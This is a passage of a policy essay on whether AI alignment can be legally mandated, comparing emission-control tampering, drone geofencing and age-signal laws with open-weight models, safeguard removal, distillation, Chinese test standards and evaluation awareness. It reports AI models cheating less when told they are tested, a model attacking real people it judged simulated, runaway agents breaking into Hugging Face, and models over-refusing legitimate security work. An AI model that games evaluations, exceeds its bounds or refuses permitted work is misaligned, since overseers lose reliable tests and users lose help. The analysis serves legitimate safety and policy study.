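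Those trucks caused far more than their share of the pollution. EPA estimates that they emitted more than 570,000 excess tons of nitrogen oxides, or about a ton per truck. According to Green Car Reports, the effect on air quality was like adding 9 million properly working diesel pickups to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck. If the 550,000 altered trucks were 15% of the fleet, the fleet numbered about 3.7 million. Adding the equivalent of 9 million more would have more than tripled its nitrogen oxide pollution, even though 85% of owners had left the controls alone.

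Policing this tampering is hard because so many small businesses are involved. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution* contrasts it with the Volkswagen scandal, in which one company had installed illegal software in millions of cars. According to Green Car Reports, the maximum federal penalties in 2020 were $48,192 for each act of tampering by a manufacturer or dealer and $4,819 for each aftermarket defeat device. It also reports that owners typically make the change when a truck is about three years old and they have less reason to worry about the factory warranty.

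The EPA made sellers of these devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. The Justice Department sued eBay in 2023 over the sale of hundreds of thousands of them, but a judge dismissed the case the next year. Federal policy then turned in the owners' favour. In November 2025 President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had gone to prison for disabling emission controls. In January 2026 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic systems, though sellers and mechanics could still face civil penalties.

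### Drones that refused to fly

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, limited where its drones could fly, although no American law required it to. The drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, a method called geofencing, and would not enter areas such as the airspace around airports. Fortune (2015) describes a version that let people with verified accounts unlock some zones, because many pilots had legitimate reasons to fly there. Other owners bought modified software that removed the limits. Most hobbyists had no reason to do so, because the limits didn't interfere with their flying.

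In January 2025 DJI announced that its apps would no longer block American customers from flying in no-fly zones and would only warn them (DJI, 2025), following a similar change in Europe the year before. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* lists nuclear power plants, airports and wildfires among the places no longer blocked. DJI argued that operators should have control. It also pointed to Remote ID, a federal rule that requires drones to broadcast their identity and position, so the police can trace a pilot after a violation. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, noted that the announcement came ten days after the Commerce Department took a step towards banning DJI's drones, which made some people doubt the company's explanation.

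That same month a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over California and temporarily put it out of service. AOPA thought geofencing might not have prevented the collision, because the aircraft's route seems to have been outside the restricted area. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made flying safer. If he was right, the public lost a useful safeguard without any owners having to defeat it, because DJI had provided it voluntarily and was free to withdraw it.

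### California's age signal

California is about to try a much gentler mandate on far more devices. In October 2025 the state enacted AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027. As CalMatters explains in *AB 1043* (2025), an operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date during account setup, but nobody has to check that the answer is true. The system then sends apps the user's age bracket (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). App developers must request this signal and generally treat it as the main evidence of the user's age.

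The original definition of an operating system provider covered volunteers who give away versions of Linux. Ageless Linux (2026), a protest project that distributes tools for removing the age feature, surveyed how others reacted that spring. Fedora's leader suggested that a file on the user's computer might be enough. The head of System76, which sells Linux computers, objected that any child could start a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one) and enter an age of 18. The makers of some calculator software decided it was "probably an operating system under these laws" and banned people in California and Colorado from using it. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, one of the most popular versions of Linux, said in *Ubuntu's response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043)* that it had no concrete plans to change anything.

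Other projects moved faster, sometimes in opposite directions. The small MidnightBSD project changed its licence to bar Californians from using it on desktops starting in 2027, according to Linux Magazine's *Some Linux Distros Skirt Age Verification Laws*, but it also built a working age system and turned it on by default. The developers of systemd, a component of most Linux systems, added a field for the user's birth date. Eleven altered copies of systemd then appeared, according to Ageless Linux. It's FOSS's *How Linux and BSD Distros Are Responding* reports that two other projects, Omarchy and Adenix, refused to comply at all. Open-source licences allow anyone to remove a feature and publish the result, so even developers who wanted to comply could not keep the signal in every copy of their software.

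Legislators made concessions for open-source software. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which promotes such software, warned that the complexity of these laws could shut down small projects and leave only large vendors. Soller (2026) told other developers in *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API* that the co-author of a similar bill in Colorado had suggested leaving open-source software out. California then passed an amending law, AB 1856, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The final Assembly vote was 69 to 0 (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026). The text published by CalMatters (2026) exempts anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Companies that remain covered can pay up to $2,500 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, but a company that makes a good-faith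 effort is not liable for a wrong signal.

The exemption probably reduces the law's coverage only slightly, because a few companies supply the systems on most phones and computers. Holwerda (2026) notes in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories* that Microsoft announced an age feature for Windows in the same week. Android could be a harder case, because Google publishes its core under an open licence but most Android phones also contain closed Google software. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies. A child who wants to avoid the signal can give a false age anyway, which is much easier than installing Linux.

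### Five questions for a mandate

These cases suggest five questions to ask before requiring software, or a feature of it, on devices that people own:

1. Does the user want the feature, or at least not mind it?
2. Can the user remove or avoid it without anyone noticing?
3. What does the user gain by removing it?
4. Does a third party check that it is still there, and does that party support the rule?
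5. Is the required software itself safe and reliable?

| Mandate | Wanted by users | Easy to escape unnoticed | Gain from escaping | Outside check | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Hardly at all | Yes, by not buying it | Privacy from wiretaps | None | Flawed checksum |
| Green Dam | By some parents | Yes | Open browsing and a safer PC | None in homes | Very insecure |
| Kazakh certificate | Hardly at all | No, some sites stopped working | Privacy, but less access | Network enforced it, browser makers blocked it | Worked by breaking users' security |
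| Broadcast flag | Hardly at all | Yes, with older receivers | Freedom to share recordings | Only on manufacturers | Never in general use |
| Diesel controls | By few owners | In many places | Power, fuel and repair savings | Inspections in some areas | Expensive faults |
| DJI geofencing | By some pilots | With some effort | Access to closed airspace | Little before Remote ID | Mostly reliable |
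| California age signal | By some parents | Yes, by giving a false age | Access to adult features | None on the stated age | Unknown before 2027 |

The second, third and fourth questions interact. Owners benefit from removing a feature if the gain is larger than the cost of removal plus the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a truck owner faces a fine of $4,819 and inspectors catch one offender in a hundred, the expected penalty is about $48, far less than a repair bill of several thousand dollars. Doubling the fine would add another $48, while an annual inspection that caught half of all offenders would raise the expected penalty to about $2,400. A government can also raise the cost of removal, as makers of locked consoles and phones have done, or reduce the gain by making the required equipment cheaper to repair.

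A mandate needs little enforcement if people gain almost nothing by removing the software. Most drone owners left geofencing on for years, although ways around it were on sale, and most truck owners kept their emission controls even though they had something real to gain by removing them. This is a respectable result for a rule meant to change what most people do, but a poor one if a minority causes most of the harm, as with the pickups.

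The answers can also change after the rule takes effect. Truck owners had more reason to tamper once the warranty mattered less and they became responsible for repairs. DJI had less reason to keep its geofence once regulators had another way to trace pilots, and the Justice Department dropped criminal charges that had deterred mechanics. A mandate that seems secure when a customer buys a device may therefore need inspections, repairs and a willing supplier for as long as people use the device.

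## Which of these lessons carry over to AI models

The lessons about copies already in circulation carry over almost unchanged, because anyone can copy an AI model as easily as DeCSS, and the owner of a copy can remove its safeguards much as truck owners remove emission controls. The lessons about the supply of new software carry over only in part, because creating a model is far harder than writing an encryption program, and running the best models takes hardware that few people own.

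| Property | Encryption program | Film on DVD | AI model | Control of models is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of file | About 100 KB | 4.7 GB | About 10 GB to more than 1,000 GB | Slightly easier |
| Hardware needed | Any computer | Any player or PC | From a good laptop to a rack of data-centre chips | Easier for the largest models |
| Cost of making a new one | One programmer's time | Often tens of millions of dollars | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | Easier |
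| Need for updates | Occasional fixes | None | A better version every few months | Easier |
| Ease of alteration | Takes skill, and mistakes ruin it | Little reason to try | Minutes of work for a few dollars | Harder |
| Who could produce a rival | Thousands of programmers | A studio, but films aren't interchangeable | A few companies, nearly all in the US and China | Easier |

Most of these differences help a regulator, but mainly before a model is released. After release, people can easily alter the model. This is a serious problem for a rule about alignment, because the behaviour it requires is the easiest part of the model to change.

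### The supply of new models

The large size of AI models does little to help a regulator. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model in December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters (another word for weights). In compressed form it is about 1,500 GB, which takes 33 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A model with 27 billion parameters takes about 18 minutes at the same speed. By comparison, downloading a DVD by modem in 2002 took nearly eight days. Models are too large to print on a T-shirt, and a website that offers the largest files to thousands of people needs a lot of bandwidth, but one determined person can download K3.1 Pro over a weekend and keep it on a single hard disk.

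Sharing weights only with approved people has also failed at least once. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) argued that designers of safeguards should assume weights will eventually become generally accessible.

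The small number of possible producers is a much bigger advantage. Bernstein's encryption program took up fewer than four pages, and three people who had met online broke the DVD lock. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put roughly three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15% in China. Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, adds that the 50 top-ranked foundation models all came from those two countries. Washington and Beijing could therefore stop most new open-weight models near the frontier if they agreed to. No two governments could have done that with encryption in the 1990s. If only one of them acted, the other country's developers would still be free to publish, as foreign programmers were then.

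People also keep wanting new models, because the best one is ordinary within a year, whereas a good encryption program can remain useful for many years. A company that relies on open weights needs new releases, so a rule that ended publication would gradually make unapproved models less attractive to business. It would do less about misuse, because an old copy is as capable as it was at release. Defenders can fix the software flaws an old model can find, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous for longer, because vaccines take much more time to produce than software fixes.

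Lawful demand did most to bring down the encryption controls, and it is already strong in AI. Huxiu reports that between early February and August 2026, American companies using OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, bought more than 30% of their tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure use) from Chinese models every week. In July, 179 start-ups signed a letter opposing broad limits on open weights. Security researchers' old complaint about intrusion software has also returned. When runaway OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face that month, the company's staff first asked commercial American models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests as if they came from an attacker. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. If approved models refuse legitimate work, some users will turn to unapproved ones.

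### What it takes to run a model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in the computer's fast memory. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. Developers have commonly stored each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. People who run models on their own machines often round each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, which cuts the memory to a quarter and slightly reduces quality. At 4 bits, 27 billion parameters need 13.5 GB, and a trillion need 500 GB. Processing text takes some more memory, so these figures are minimums.

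| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that would hold it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A good laptop, or one 32 GB gaming card | $1,999, the card's list price in January 2025 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven 80 GB data-centre chips | $14 to $28 an hour to rent |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | Nineteen 80 GB data-centre chips | $38 to $76 an hour to rent |

The chip in the last two rows is Nvidia's H100, which cloud companies rented out for about $2 to $4 an hour in 2025. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed. Some desktop computers fall in between. In March 2025 Apple began selling one with 512 GB of memory, just above the minimum for a trillion parameters, for about $9,500, though a model that size would run slowly on it.

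These costs prevent a hobbyist from running K3.1 Pro on a laptop, but they would not stop a company or a criminal group with some money. Renting the chips for a weekend would cost roughly $1,800 to $3,600, though the customer would have to go through a cloud company, which a government can regulate. Buying the 19 chips instead would cost close to half a million dollars at 2024 prices of $25,000 or more per H100.

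Most people who want an open-weight model don't need any of this hardware, because many companies host such models cheaply. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the cost of cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair could solve reliably. A task cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar ability on narrow tasks.

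The hardware needed for any fixed level of ability also keeps shrinking. Gomes cites Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Better chips explain only a small part of this. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, so they roughly halved over the two years in which the price of GPT-3.5-level answers fell 280-fold. The remaining factor of about 140 must have come from smaller and better-trained models, more efficient software, and competition between sellers. Export controls on chips can do little about those improvements, because they spread as research papers and published weights.

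In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier (*Open-weight models*). If that still holds, each new level of ability stays out of reach of consumer hardware for only about a year.

### How long safeguards last in public weights

Researchers showed early on that safety training is easy to remove. In 2023, one team removed it from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 while keeping the model's general abilities. In 2024, another researcher did the same to two Llama 3 models on a single data-centre chip, taking one minute for the smaller model and half an hour for the 70-billion-parameter one.

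The finding still holds, although these models are now old. Gomes cites AISI's 2025 conclusion that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards, and that techniques to prevent tampering were still insufficient. In July 2026 AISI still described refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. Removing safeguards no longer requires much expertise either, because people have published programs that do it automatically.

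Some open-weight models refuse little even as released. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but this did not stop the testers. NIST found that GLM-5.2 would help develop working cyberattacks and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, though it may resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) better than other Chinese models the agency had tested. A legal standard could improve these safeguards by obliging developers to do at least the training that some of them now skip, but it could not make the improvement last.

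The diesel pickups are the closest earlier case. Removing a model's safeguards, though, costs almost nothing, and someone working alone on a private machine is very unlikely to be penalized, so the decision to remove them depends almost entirely on what that person stands to gain. Most people who want help with a spreadsheet or a school essay gain nothing by removing refusals, so they will probably leave them in place, as most drone owners left geofencing on. But the people who would gain most include those the safeguards are meant to stop. The rule would therefore work well for ordinary use but badly for deliberate misuse, at least if it relied on training alone.

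### Attempts to make safeguards last

Henderson and colleagues proposed that developers build models whose weights resist retraining for harmful tasks. They aimed to make such retraining require so much data or computing that an attacker would do better to start from scratch. During training, their method repeatedly simulates an attacker adapting the model to a forbidden task, then adjusts the weights to make the next attempt less successful while keeping performance on the permitted task. They tested it on a small BERT-type language model that was supposed to classify people's professions from text but be hard to adapt to identifying their gender. The method largely worked, but the model was tiny and there was only one forbidden task.

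In 2024 Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied a similar idea to modern chat models in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In their own tests, the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of further training but somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Within months, other researchers found that modest changes to the tests could make the safeguards fail. They warned that such tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A regulator would face the same problem, because a developer can truthfully report that a model resisted every attack the developer tried.

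The defences were still failing in 2026, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reported in May. *INSEP* (2026) proposed another defence in November, but new defences have tended to look strong until somebody else attacked them.

Filtering the training data has worked better, because the model never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on dangerous biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not noticeably harm other abilities. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the missing material, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training had typically failed after less than a tenth as much further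 training.

However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which matters more now that models routinely search the web and read long documents. The experiments used small models, and a much larger one might work out some of what the filter had removed. Filtering also suits harms that depend on specialised facts. Attacking a computer network draws on the same programming knowledge as building or defending one, so a developer could not filter out that knowledge without making the model useless to programmers. Filtering also does not make a model honest or keep it within its instructions, both of which are central to alignment in the ordinary sense.

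This suggests a narrow rule that could still work after a model's weights are published. Developers who release weights would have to leave certain biological and chemical material out of the training data. The rule would apply before training, when developers are few and easy to find. It would cover part of the second half of the working definition of alignment, the refusal of seriously harmful tasks. No published method makes the rest of alignment comparably durable.

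### Copying a model through its answers

The darknet argument does not seem to apply to a hosted model, because customers never receive a file they could share. Distillation partly removes this protection, because a rival can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers. The new model may not pick up the original's safeguards, since the rival chooses which answers to use. Anthropic argued in 2026 that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep those safeguards.

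Developers reported such copying on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later told the US Senate that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. That averages about 13 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily send, so a provider that looked only at each account's volume would have trouble spotting the copying. ClawBeat's news digest *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports 151 million exchanges for a single Alibaba operation.

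In September, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot worked fast, because it announced K3 about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had also fitted Fable 5 with classifiers against distillation.

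It is harder to establish how much these companies benefited from distillation than how much of it they did. The agencies infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but these are better evidence of effort than of benefit. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Still, nobody would maintain tens of thousands of accounts for something worthless, and the agencies say that distillation greatly shortened development and cut its cost. They call DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If they are right, building a rival model costs less than the cost of original development suggests, though it still requires chips and skilled engineers.

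Distillation is slower and less faithful than copying a file. The copier has to pay for the answers and the training, and usually ends up with a weaker model. The provider can also try to stop it while it is happening. The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers and sharing intelligence with other companies. Banning distillation outright would be a mistake because developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other signatories of the July industry letter wanted narrower legal and commercial remedies against illicit extraction.

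### How long a control can last

A control that keeps an ability inside hosted models lasts only until an open-weight model has the same ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by counting back from each open-weight release to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but its lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December because nobody had published a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. These figures vary too much to show a steady trend.

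Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's index of general ability showed an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. NIST judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers train towards the public tests, perhaps unintentionally. Anyone planning a rule should therefore treat the gaps of two or three months as the low end.

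For cyberattacks, one of the abilities regulators worry about most, AISI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Kimi K3 did well on general tests, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and NIST's AI testing centre, placed its cyber ability significantly below that of the newest closed models. AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its own result whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models had made in April.

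These figures suggest that a new general ability is exclusive to hosted models for roughly three to ten months and reaches consumer hardware after about a year. Legislation is slower, and most of California's age-signal law takes effect nearly 15 months after it was enacted. That is long enough for open-weight models to overtake every closed model that was on sale when the governor signed it. A statute that named particular models or a fixed level of ability would be largely obsolete by the time it took effect.

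A control can last longer if it always applies to the most capable models. As long as open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months, the newest abilities exist only on servers that a government can reach, even if older models have spread beyond its control. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, and a few months can be valuable for fixing software flaws if people use them. Defenders may not always get that long. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

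The gap could widen if China stopped its developers from publishing their best weights, or if American companies got better at blocking distillation. Companies could also keep their strongest models for internal use, which would prevent rivals from querying and distilling them. Raschka's figures already leave out such models, so the gap between the best existing models and the best downloadable ones is probably larger than 93 days.

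## Writing a requirement that can be tested

A statute that names particular models soon goes out of date, so a rule needs to define compliance in a way that covers later models and that an inspector can apply. A drafter can require people to use models from an approved list, require models to reach a certain result in tests, or require developers to follow a certain process. China and the European Union both have rules in force, with China relying mainly on tests and the European Union mainly on process.

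### Lists, tests and processes

A list of registered models is the easiest kind of requirement for a deployer to obey, because a bank that wants to use a model only has to look it up. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national database in which developers would have to register the most capable models before release. They would state each model's size, training data and computing power, and the results of any safety tests. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and developers who failed to register would pay a percentage of their turnover as a penalty.

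The proposal leaves out licences and mandatory standards, so an entry in the register would show that the government knew about a model, not that the model was safe. To make the register a list of aligned models, officials would have to approve each entry, and approve it again whenever the model changed. If every change to a hosted model's filters needed approval, providers would be slower to fix dangerous faults.

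A requirement based on tests can cover any developer's model from the day it appears, and developers can choose how to pass. But a test covers only a sample of behaviour, and some of the worst failures are rare. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A thousand answers without a failure therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. An inspector would need about 30,000 such answers to confirm a rate below 0.01%, the figure Anthropic gave for Mythos 5.1's evasions, and the questions would have to resemble real use.

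A process requirement sets out steps the developer must take, such as assessing risks before release, guarding the weights and reporting accidents. It can cover dangers that no test measures yet, but a developer can complete every step and still release a badly behaved model.

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as Gomes explains. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

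Enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). A process rule depends heavily on what companies tell the regulator. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Yicai also reports that lawmakers have postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products.

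### China's question banks

China has gone furthest in turning a vague demand about a model's behaviour into numbers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", a phrase at least as vague as "aligned", and must not generate material such as incitement to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator, which in practice means getting approval before launch. The measures exempt research and products that companies don't offer to the public in mainland China.

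The numbers are in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing system. It lists 31 risks, including separatism, ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets, and sets out how to test for them.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
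|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions covering the 17 risks in the standard's first two groups, which include subversion, violence, obscenity and discrimination | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, beliefs and gender | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

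Without the last test, a company could pass with a model that refused to discuss anything sensitive. Any rule about alignment needs a similar limit.

The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, so the main test measures behaviour that remains if the company publishes the weights, unlike a test of Claude Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on. Providers must also screen what users type, and the standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords for this.

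The pass marks are less strict than they look. A model that refuses only 94% of all the questions it should refuse has about a 28% chance of scoring at least 95% on a random sample of 300. If the company may try four times with fresh samples, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 73%. A regulator can prevent this by counting every attempt. Companies also generally build their own question banks, which must meet the standard's minimum sizes and should be updated at least monthly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped to draft the standard, so it is unlikely to require anything they can't do.

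Officials also test the models themselves. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that they were putting their own questions to models before approving them. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of that year. After launch, providers must monitor use, have staff follow up complaints and suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. In June 2025 the CAC said a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 products. Its targets included services that had skipped filing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the standard, doubts that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

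The system works on the large public services, whose owners have a great deal to lose, but it did not work on copies abroad. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and people who ran it on their own machines found that it still avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or gave the official line on them. Within a month the American search company Perplexity had released an altered version called R1 1776. The company had identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and trained the model to answer them. Perplexity reported that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before.

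Microsoft published its own version in April 2025 and said that it answered 99.3% of prompts on the blocked topics. Microsoft had also trained the model to produce less harmful material. Its version was therefore further from what Chinese law requires but probably closer to what most people would call aligned. A rule that treated every alteration as a loss of safety would have misclassified it.

### How Volkswagen passed its tests

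Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that met a requirement only during inspection. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected this procedure from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully when it detected a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

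Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the emissions of three diesel cars in ordinary driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid for the tests. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

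Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The test was easy to cheat because the company knew exactly what it would involve and the conditions were unlike those on real roads. From 2017 the EU required road tests for new car models in addition to laboratory tests.

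### Models that recognise a test

Language models now often notice that they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test runs, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site Ifeng, summarising the study, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

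A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether suspicion does change behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative, but regulators should worry about a model that cheats less when it is told it is being tested.

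Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one moved its scores substantially, in opposite directions. A model that guesses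 a test's purpose wrongly may therefore fail the test even if it does the same thing properly in real work.

The opposite mistake, taking real people for simulated ones, can hurt people outside the test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believed nothing was real. A legal test should do the same, because otherwise developers could excuse almost any failure by claiming the model thought the situation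 was simulated.

The Volkswagen case differs from that of Mythos 5.2 in intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their switch to deceive, so prosecutors could look for the people responsible, and the company pleaded guilty to crimes in 2017. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic programmed Mythos 5.2 to look for tests, and the company published figures on how often awareness of a test seemed to affect the model's choices. A rule that punished only deliberate deception would miss this problem, so the rule has to depend on the model's behavior. A developer that knowingly trains a model on the examiners' questions would be closer to Volkswagen.

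Examiners can make tests harder to recognise. AISI simulated a coding agent's work inside an AI company, basing some tasks on its own staff's real use. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did with a standard tool. Keeping questions secret and testing the version customers use also help.

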